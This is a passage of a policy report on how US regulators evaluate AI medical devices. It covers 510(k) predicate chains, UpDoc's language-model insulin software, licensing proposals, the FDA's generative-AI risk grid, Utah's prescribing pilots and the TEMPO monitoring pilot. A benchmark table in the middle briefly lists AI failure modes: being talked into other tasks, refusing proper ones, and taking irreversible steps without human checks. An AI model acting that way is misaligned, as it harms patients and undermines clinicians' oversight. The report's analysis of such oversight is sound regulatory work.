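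The best-known failure of this kind involved the ASR XL, a hip replacement sold by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. Its metal parts rubbed against each other. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's ancestry through 95 different devices. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010. The BMJ reported that metal debris from wear had set off a reaction that destroyed the soft tissue around the joint and left some patients with long-term disability. DePuy told the journal that its decision to recall the hips when it did was appropriate.

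The hip belonged to a high-risk type of device that Congress had intended for premarket approval, so it isn't a typical 510(k) product. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for moving such devices to the stricter pathway, and by December 2012 the agency still hadn't finished, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using 510(k) for high-risk devices than against using it at all. The lesson for AI is that a long list of cleared predecessors gives little assurance if the part that matters is new. A failing hip is also painful, so it is much easier to notice than a missed tumour.

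### What AI devices are compared with

AI devices often perform a different task from their predicates, or perform the same task in a different way. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from products without AI in the first generation. The AI's task changed frequently along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology.

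A predicate without AI can still be adequate. If an older program measured the same thing by simpler means, a regulator can compare the results and ignore the method. A change of task is more worrying, because the predicate's record is little evidence that the new software does its job. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers products for intensive care, describes three whose predicates were meant for different conditions, body parts and kinds of image. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, so the concern about safety rests mainly on the weakness of the comparison.

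More recent devices usually have AI predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identified 141 main predicates for devices cleared in 2024, of which 91 used AI. All but four of the 141 had themselves come through 510(k), so any independent proof of safety and effectiveness usually came from an even earlier device. Fourteen predicates served more than one new device, and for these the median gap between the predicate's clearance and its reuse was 1.4 years. That is a short time to discover rare or hidden errors, so the argument from experience is weaker for these programs than for a product with a long history, such as a scalpel.

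### How much to read into missing trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 linked trials among 1,357 AI devices. The clinical evidence for these devices is thin, but the count doesn't show that companies test almost nothing on patients. An FDA summary written at clearance is unlikely to link to a trial that began later, and an automated literature search by product name can miss published studies.

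Many companies have clinical data that never appears in a trial registry. In the review of 903 devices that Hayes describes, 505 had some clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them. Almost a quarter had none, and for nearly a fifth it was unclear from the public documents whether there was one. Most common were retrospective studies, which run the software on past cases. These studies are useful but can overstate a product's performance, as the laboratory test of IDx-DR did.

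The 34 linked studies also have weaknesses. Four were retrospective, although all 34 are counted as prospective in the paper's headline figure. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only three concerned radiology, which had 1,059 devices, compared with 12 for cardiology, which had 126.

When a trial is missing, a hospital usually can't check from public evidence whether the device helps patients. The absence doesn't show that the device is unsafe, or even that nobody tested it. The FDA may still have made the right decision if it has good unpublished data, but researchers can't use that data to find out where the device fails. The gap also undermines equivalence itself, because a strong comparison with an earlier product requires good information about that product, and much of the public information is missing.

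### UpDoc and its predicate

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 what it called the first cleared medical software that lets patients interact directly with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The FDA had cleared the product (K253281) on December 23, 2025, less than three months after receiving the application. The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules.

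The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator from Hygieia that had itself been cleared through 510(k). Patients enter data into it with a keypad. The FDA classifies both devices under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value" calculators, a category named after software for lung tests. UpDoc's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its letter, lists software, security and usability testing, then states, "No clinical testing was performed." FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* adds that patients and clinicians took part in the usability studies and could perform the critical tasks safely. Neither document mentions language models, which may explain why Mesko found no authorised devices using generative AI.

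Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* offers a plausible reading of these records and a related patent. The language model probably holds the conversation and turns it into structured data, and a fixed procedure then calculates the dose. If so, the predicate covers the calculation fairly well but the conversation much less well, because it takes input from a keypad and so carries no risk of misheard speech.

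Suppose a patient says her blood sugar is 115 and the software records 150. With a target range of 80 to 130, the correct reading would require no change in dose. But the recorded reading could contribute to a higher dose of insulin, which might push her blood sugar dangerously low. The calculation would be correct for the recorded number, so a doctor reviewing the log could easily miss the mistake. As safeguards, UpDoc limits each dose change to 20% by default, stops giving doses if the patient reports unexpected symptoms, and can take readings straight from a glucose meter. The usability studies may also have tested for misheard numbers, but the public summaries don't include an error rate for the conversation.

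The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. The plan allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin and new ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. This is a sensible limit on the part of the software that the predicate covers, but a new language could still introduce errors for patients whom the original usability studies didn't include.

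UpDoc can now serve as a predicate. Another company could cite it for a language model that has somewhat more freedom in what it tells patients, and a third company could then cite that product. The FDA could stop the chain by deciding that the extra freedom raises different questions of safety, but it would have to recognise the step at which this happened.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on similarity to earlier designs. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the certificate of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had to show that the parts it had changed were safe, and could rely on earlier approvals for much of the rest. Airlines benefited from the similarity too, because pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, a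 large customer, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, according to a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessor. MCAS acted on the reading from a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known about this change. The pilots' manual didn't explain the system.

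In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had tested the MAX far more heavily than companies test most 510(k) products, so a general lack of testing doesn't explain the failure. Reviewers gave the new software too little attention because Boeing had presented it as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft. A 510(k) reviewer could make a similar mistake when an applicant describes a language model as another way to enter data.

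Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, less than five months after the first. Investigators could see from the flight recorders what the software had done. If a series of nodule programs lost ten points of sensitivity over five generations, there would be no crash to investigate. For each missed nodule, the hospital's records would show only a scan that the software had marked as clear.

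## The view that AI should earn autonomy as clinicians do

A newly qualified doctor starts treating patients long before she has shown that she can work alone. She has passed exams, and senior doctors check her decisions, closely at first and then less often, but she stays under supervision until they are sure of her. Several researchers want regulators to treat medical AI the same way. The developer would still carry the burden of proof, but until it had provided the evidence, the system would be used under supervision rather than kept off the market.

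The argument is strongest for systems that accept open-ended input. A company can test nodule software on a representative set of scans, because every input is a scan and every output is a set of marks. But patients can say anything to a chatbot, in any order. The FDA accepts in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical schools have the same problem. Nobody can examine a student on every patient she will meet, so examiners test a sample of what she should know, and hospitals then gradually give her more independence.

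### Proposals to license AI

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out one version of this view in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence limited to that setting and a defined scope. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe on its own, and would lapse after a year or two unless the regulator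 renewed it.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the system, and its certificates would bind the states. Bergman would also put part of the burden of proof on hospitals by having each one test the software on its own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning against relying on the vendor's figures.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal in JAMA Health Forum in 2026. They would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device" (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board should certify it. Patel's employer develops such models and could gain from escaping device review. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it matters who would write the exams.

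Oscar Freyer and colleagues, in Nature Medicine (2025), are less committed to the idea. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) describes autonomy earned through structured training as one of their long-term options. In the medium term, they prefer voluntary pathways that rely more on data from actual use. For now, regulators could use enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce certain requirements.

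Licensing doesn't by itself determine who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would also license clinical AI, but its board would need a two-thirds majority for any rule that restricted an AI's scope of practice or limited entry to the market. This would put the burden on those who wanted the AI to do less. If five of nine members thought the evidence too weak and wanted a limit, they would lose the vote.

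### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper describes how a procedure modelled on the way clinicians earn autonomy might work. It is a request for comment and sets no policy. The FDA says the paper does not tell companies what evidence to submit, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

The paper's two measures of risk, independence and harm, form the axes of a grid. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high, though the software only gives information in both cases. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. A company couldn't lower its product's place on the grid by adding "talk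 to your doctor" to a firm instruction. It also couldn't avoid risk by sending everyone to hospital, because the FDA counts needless escalation as harm.

A conversation can also move across the grid. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that starts with general information and becomes more directive with each turn. Testing only the chatbot's first answers would not reveal this change.

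The grid has no axis for whether anyone would notice an error, which is a serious gap. One of the FDA's adjustments addresses this indirectly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a measurement that comes with no recommendation can still carry significant risk if users can't tell whether it is correct. The severity axis also seems to measure the harm from only one wrong output at a time, so a slightly wrong dose might rank low even if a million people received it.

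Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper also doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. A developer can therefore place its product on the grid without knowing what it would have to prove.

### Exams and supervised practice for software

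Benchmarking, the FDA's counterpart to a medical exam, tests the finished product without patients. The agency would choose among ten elements based on the product's use and risk. The examples below draw on Innolitics' account of the paper.

| Area | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Reassures a patient who is getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Lets a user talk it into other tasks, or refuses proper ones |
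| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Sounds confident about outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Overlooks a drug interaction |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | Confuses units of measurement |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses words the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Changes its answer when the question is reworded |
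| Generalisability | Subgroups | Does worse with certain accents |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting | Takes an irreversible step with no human check |

This is much broader than a multiple-choice exam. Testing with varied accents might catch the misheard blood sugar reading in the UpDoc example, but a check for implausible numbers wouldn't, because 150 is a plausible reading.

The second part, clinical confirmation, has five levels. The developer can start with retrospective data, which work well for images but less well for conversations, because past patients were answering someone else's questions, not the product's. The second level is shadow deployment, in which the product runs alongside live care but staff don't see its output. At the third level, trained actors play patients. At the fourth, clinicians judge the product's output on real cases. The fifth and most demanding level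 is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, which is best suited to showing what happens to patients when people act on the output. The FDA says that it "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case".

FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. If so, comparing AI to doctors changes the terminology more than the evidence required. The paper's more radical suggestion is that monitoring after sale might make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

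### Which doctor should the AI match?

For many products, the FDA suggests comparing performance with a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A device can meet one of these standards and fail the other. IDx-DR, for example, fell short of the expert graders in its trial but did better than practising ophthalmologists had in earlier studies.

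A less obvious problem with using the median doctor as the benchmark is that the median can differ from the average patient's risk. Suppose five doctors make errors in 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 14% of cases. The median doctor errs in 3%, but if each sees the same number of patients, the average patient faces a 6% risk. An AI with a 4% error rate would do worse than the median doctor but still cut errors by a third if it replaced all five. If it replaced only the best three, it would increase errors. An AI might also beat the median overall by handling routine cases very well while missing an emergency that almost any doctor would recognise.

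Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is also asking whether to compare a product with the care patients would get without it, which might be a delayed visit or no visit. That seems the right comparison for Bergman's rural clinic. But a product that passes there could then spread to a city hospital and replace good doctors. Bergman's proposal guards against this by tying the licence to a setting.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

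Utah has begun to let AI earn autonomy in stages. In January 2026 the state started a 12-month pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The software can't start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

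According to Healthesystems, the contract has physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and after that reviews are monthly. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) instead that the first 250 renewals in each category of medication are reviewed, and then a random 10% are checked.

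The state published results after five months, when physicians were still checking everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of its recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither physician approved the remaining 3% or so. In January the company had told Fortune that its system matched clinicians 99.2% of the time.

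Those three disputed recommendations may not have been dangerous errors, and some of the other 97 may have been wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They also saw the AI's recommendation before judging it, and approving a recommendation is easier than reaching it independently. Shadow deployment would have avoided this by having physicians decide first. The sample is also small. If 250 patients had made one request each, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and five disputes among them would be compatible with a true dispute rate of about 1% to 6%.

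A reviewing physician may also lack the information needed to spot a mistake. If she sees only what the patient told the software, she can't know about a kidney problem that never came up. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown of the AI prescribing pilot because it thought automated renewals bypassed critical safeguards, Medical Economics (2026) reports. The state refused, replying that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it won't apply to the later ones.

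A second Utah pilot goes further by letting AI issue new prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that software from Nolla Health could prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. On the FDA's grid, this would probably count as very independent action with fairly limited consequences, which makes it a sensible place to experiment.

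The table shows how likely each pilot's reviewers would be to see at least one error by the end of a stage, for three possible error rates. It assumes one decision per patient and reviewers who recognise every error.

| Patients reviewed so far | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 | Error in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Nolla, first 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
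| Doctronic, first 250 | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| Doctronic, first 1,250 | over 99% | 71% | 12% |

Nolla's first stage would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. If the physician recognised only half of the errors, that chance would rise to about 60%. Seeing one error in 100 patients would be compatible with a true rate as low as 1 in 4,000 or as high as 1 in 18. These stages can catch a plainly bad system, but they can't show that serious errors are rare.

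The weekly sample could eventually reveal rarer errors, depending on its size. If Nolla's AI wrote 400 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 21 errors a year, and the sample would include roughly one of them. Missing the rest may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be much less so for insulin.

Both pilots, as described, move to the next stage after a certain number of patients. In a residency, by contrast, a hospital can hold back a trainee who has put in the time but still makes too many mistakes. If a stage is supposed to show competence, someone has to decide in advance what error rate counts as failing it.

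### How a model differs from a doctor

Doctors make many of their mistakes independently of one another, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 100 patients who take a particular pair of drugs, and 5% of the doctors don't know that the drugs interact. About 5,000 patients are at risk, and colleagues will probably notice many of the errors. If one model treats all 100,000 patients and has a 5% chance of missing the interaction, the expected number at risk is still 5,000. But if the model does miss it, all 100,000 are at risk, and a second opinion from the same model wouldn't catch the error.

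The analogy's defenders can reply that identical copies have advantages. One exam covers every copy, and one correction fixes them all. An error repeated thousands of times also leaves a pattern in the records that people can find if they look for it. Doctors sometimes make the same mistake together too, as they did when they overprescribed opioids in the United States. These replies are good once somebody has found the error. Until then, regulators would do well to cap the number of patients that one version of a model can treat, and to raise the cap only as evidence accumulates.

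Exams may also predict less about a model than about a person. A student who passes the licensing exam has usually spent years around patients, so her score is also a sign of abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that someone looks ill. A model can have the knowledge without those abilities, and it may have seen the questions in training. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated in this way. Even on a narrow task, IDx-DR did worse in clinics than in laboratory testing.

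Bergman and his co-authors put supervised practice after exams, so their approach depends mostly on the supervised stage, which in Utah is short. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who sits on an FDA advisory committee, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output. In August 2026 Emanuel himself, with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two others, argued that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who step in to correct it are likely to make its results worse, according to Medical Economics. If they are right, supervision is useful mainly as a test and should end once the AI passes. But someone would still have to show that the AI was consistently better, which a few hundred reviewed prescriptions can't do.

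The remaining difference between doctors and AI models is that a doctor has a personal reason to be careful, because she can lose her licence and be sued. A company can face similar penalties for what its model does. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, and Bergman would give the institution that deploys a system real responsibility for it. Withdrawing a model's licence would stop every copy at once, which is a heavier penalty than any single doctor faces, so a regulator might hesitate to do it, especially where a town has no human doctor.

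Penalties also depend on someone noticing the mistake. Slides from a State of Utah working group on clinical AI list the lack of any standard reporting of near misses or adverse events as a regulatory gap. Medical boards have a similar weakness with human doctors because they act largely on complaints, and patients rarely know when their doctor has missed something. Like time-limited approval, a licence that expires could improve on the human system because the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a complaint to act.

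## The view that AI should be released and then monitored

Utah's prescribing pilots already gather much of their evidence from real patients, with physicians checking the early decisions. Some device developers want regulators to rely on evidence from real use far more widely. Under their approach, a company would do modest testing before release and then keep measuring how its product performs, and the regulator would step in if the results were poor. Whether the company still carries the burden of proof depends on what happens if the results are poor or never arrive.

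### The case for learning from use

Innolitics, which helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, argues that the FDA should ask for less evidence before sale and more after it, because a trial before release tests only one version of a product and the company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as the product is in use. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change. Innolitics is right that performance can shift once a product reaches ordinary clinics, but a trial before release revealed IDx-DR's drop in performance.

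Real use also produces far more data than a trial. Suppose a program for diabetic eye disease screens 20,000 people a month. A tenth of them have the disease, and the program misses 8% of those, or 160 people. It also correctly clears 90% of the healthy people. In one month it would screen over twenty times as many people as the IDx-DR trial enrolled, but nobody could detect the 160 missed cases from the results alone, because the program would have cleared them all. If experts re-examined a random 500 of the people it had cleared, they would find about five missed cases a month. After a year they would have found about 60, compared with 25 in the IDx-DR trial. Monitoring can therefore produce better evidence than a trial if somebody pays for the checks.

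Developers can also correct software within days, whereas a surgeon has to operate again to replace a faulty hip. But developers can't correct a hidden failure until someone notices it.

The remaining argument is that patients go without care while a company gathers proof. In comments to the FDA on October 19, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. It wants requirements that rise in proportion to risk and take account of controls after sale, a more moderate position than releasing products untested. *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a related "chicken-and-egg" problem. Companies struggle to get authorisation and insurance coverage without data from real use, but they can't get those data while hospitals and insurers are reluctant to adopt the product.

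### How the TEMPO pilot works

The FDA is testing a version of this approach in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a payment scheme that started in July 2026 within Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. ACCESS makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, and the payments depend on measurable improvements in health. Companies normally need FDA authorisation before offering a device to manage such conditions.

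Under the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a company first emails a statement of interest that describes its device and lists the legal requirements it wants the FDA not to enforce. These can include premarket authorisation, the investigational device exemption, and the rules on informed consent and ethics-board review. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not have the potential to put patients at serious risk. Four groups of conditions qualify: early signs of heart and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety.

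The FDA then asks selected applicants for more information, and suggests they include data showing that the device is "adequately safe" and works as designed, and some reason to expect that patients could benefit. This is a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness required for premarket approval. The agency also suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan, a way to limit risks, a timetable for a later marketing application, and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks.

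If the FDA accepts the company, it uses enforcement discretion, stating which requirements it does not intend to enforce for use within ACCESS. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company that wants to offer the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS still generally needs authorisation. During the pilot, the company must collect data from real use and share them with the FDA, which expects it to apply eventually for 510(k) clearance or another authorisation. The agency that runs Medicare monitors results, may remove organisations that fail its quality, safety or outcome standards, and will publish outcomes adjusted for patients' risk.

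### The first four participants

The FDA plans to select up to about ten companies for each group of conditions. It named Dexcom on July 22, 2026, and three more companies had joined by August 21, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. No others seem to have joined by early December.

| Company | Product | Clinician's role |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Uses glucose readings to guide patients and help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Sees the data and AI insights along with the patient |
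| Cadence | Helps start and adjust drugs for Stage 2 hypertension | Uses the software and supervises the medication |
| Limbic | Delivers therapy for depression or anxiety through phone calls with an AI voice | Reviews sessions and progress, and can take over |
| SonderMind | Phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety | Supervises the therapy or medication that the app accompanies |

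Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, according to Becker's, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Dexcom's insights as generative too. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

When the FDA launched TEMPO, it gave prediabetes, back strain and depression as examples of suitable conditions. Cadence's product seems riskier than those examples suggest, because the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug can make an older person faint. Cadence (2026) says that the software works within preset eligibility criteria and fixed safety checks, and is meant only for professionals who can prescribe. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how carefully those professionals review its suggestions.

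No results from the pilot appear to be public yet. ACCESS has only been open since July, so the first six-monthly reports might reach the FDA in early 2027. They will need careful reading because people tend to enrol when their blood pressure or depression is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. The FDA's notice suggests performance goals but doesn't mention a comparison group, so a company could report large improvements that its product did little to cause.

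Tying payment to outcomes gives companies a good reason to help their patients on average, but much less reason to look for rare harm. If 60% of the patients using an AI therapist got better, the average outcome would look excellent even if the software failed to recognise a suicidal remark from one patient in 1,000. The payments may also lead companies to supervise the software less. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, so companies have to find cheaper ways to deliver care. A company could cut costs by having clinicians spend less time reviewing sessions.

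### What Limbic had shown beforehand

A company can provide good evidence before release even if its product will also be monitored afterwards. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that Limbic's application to TEMPO was over 100 pages long and included nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation in Nature Medicine, and says the other three participants have published little about the study designs behind their products.

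Limbic had experience too. It says its tools have supported 850,000 patients in Britain and a dozen US states, and one of its products was the first mental health AI that Britain certified as a Class IIa medical device. But much of this experience was with other uses. In the US, its tools have helped with tasks such as intake, scheduling and support during treatment, while the new service, Unpacked, provides 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, largely to older people. A recent Limbic study found that patients formed a stronger bond with a voice agent than with the same therapy delivered by text, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they recovered faster.

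Limbic therefore entered with much more evidence than the rules clearly required, but still has to show that this particular service works. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot. Cadence is in a similar position. It reports that its remote care programme nearly doubled the share of patients with controlled blood pressure, but the study, which company staff helped to write, covers the whole programme and didn't test the software in the pilot.

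### Less evidence before sale in return for monitoring

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether to apply the same idea to generative AI devices more generally, accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring. The paper describes three kinds of monitoring, which detect different problems. Repeating the original benchmark would reveal that a model had changed, which is useful when a device maker rents its model from another company that may update it without warning. It would not reveal a change in the patients, which tracking drift in real use might, though tracking drift could not by itself establish whether the answers had got worse. Independent clinicians would need to review a sample of real conversations to establish that, which is the most informative method and probably the most expensive.

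The FDA asks whether AI systems could do some of the supervision to make it cheaper. Innolitics has proposed testing products every night on AI-generated cases, with another AI model helping to establish the right answers. This could catch a sudden change by the next morning. But if the product and the second model had both learned the same outdated advice, the tests would miss the error every night, so people would still have to check some of the results.

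The idea of accepting less evidence before sale is older than generative AI. FDA Law Blog notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence for effectiveness, but that in its experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Formal policy on generative AI could be years away. According to Covington, the FDA's earlier AI policy developed partly through decisions on individual products, several years before the guidance appeared. Decisions about a few TEMPO participants could similarly influence what later companies expect.

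The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics wanted the FDA to accept the trade and urged other companies to comment on it. The Chamber mainly wanted requirements to match risk, without sudden jumps between categories. Doctors' and hospitals' groups concentrated on who would be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products.

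### Would the trade bind both sides?

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, 2025). It received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances, and suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, might need none. Locked models can still become less accurate as clinics and patients change.

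The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do more monitoring, since many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to do it. Patients' advocates also asked for more monitoring. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that when a device fails, patients may face extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care, little of which the usual measures capture.

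The industry's positions do not strictly contradict each other. AdvaMed was commenting on AI devices in general, many of which had already gone through review, and a company could reasonably oppose a universal duty to monitor while accepting monitoring in exchange for an easier review. The danger is that companies get both things they asked for, and so provide less evidence before sale with no firm duty to produce it afterwards.

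According to FDA Law Blog, the discussion paper's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, while its ideas for evaluation before sale appear to fit within existing processes. The FDA could therefore accept weaker evidence before sale and later find that it can't make companies monitor their products. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who advises on medical devices, told MedTech Dive that she expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". A fair trade would be to make monitoring a condition of authorisation, so that a company that stopped reporting would lose permission to sell. If the FDA lacks the power to do that, Congress would need to grant it before the agency accepted weaker evidence.

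### Objections to TEMPO

Newberger (2025), in *You Better Move Fast*, questions whether the FDA can legally let some devices onto the market through TEMPO without authorisation while requiring it for similar products outside the programme. The FDA had recently insisted that uncleared blood-pressure products offered no assurance of safety or effectiveness, then opened a pilot that could include them. Defenders can reply that regulators often choose not to enforce a rule where the risk is low, and that TEMPO is small and temporary. That is a reasonable defence of 40 pilot projects, but it would be a poor legal basis for letting thousands of products skip review. Newberger still calls the pilot overdue because Medicare has rarely paid for such tools.

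The possible waiver of the consent rules sounds more alarming, but providers must obtain "enhanced consent" from Medicare patients before using a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. This partly answers the objection, since patients who know the product is part of a pilot can refuse it. Enhanced consent doesn't replace an ethics board, which would also ask whether the risks were acceptable and whether anyone was checking for harm. The FDA decides which rules to waive for each company, so some companies may still have to follow the ordinary ones.

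Companies propose their own performance goals and safety limits, as they do for ordinary trials, and in both cases the FDA can reject the plan. Critics can also object to this arrangement, but secrecy is the bigger problem. Anyone can read the thresholds that IDx-DR had to meet. But the FDA's first list of TEMPO participants, published in July, described what Dexcom's product was for without giving performance goals, so outsiders could not tell what would count as failure.

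The most serious objection is that a product is hard to remove once people rely on it. Newberger thinks it would be very odd for a company to seek authorisation for a device that Medicare already pays for and clinicians already use. Suppose that after two years an AI therapist has 30,000 patients and the data on its benefits are ambiguous. Such data would probably have kept it off the market before release, but removing it now would end the treatment of 30,000 people, many of whom couldn't find a human therapist, so the FDA would be tempted to wait for one more report. TEMPO's size does limit the number of people affected, and Medicare could end a product's use in the pilot by stopping payment. But the FDA's notice sets no date when permission automatically ends, and the agency only expects to discuss a timetable with each company.

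### What monitoring needs in order to count as proof

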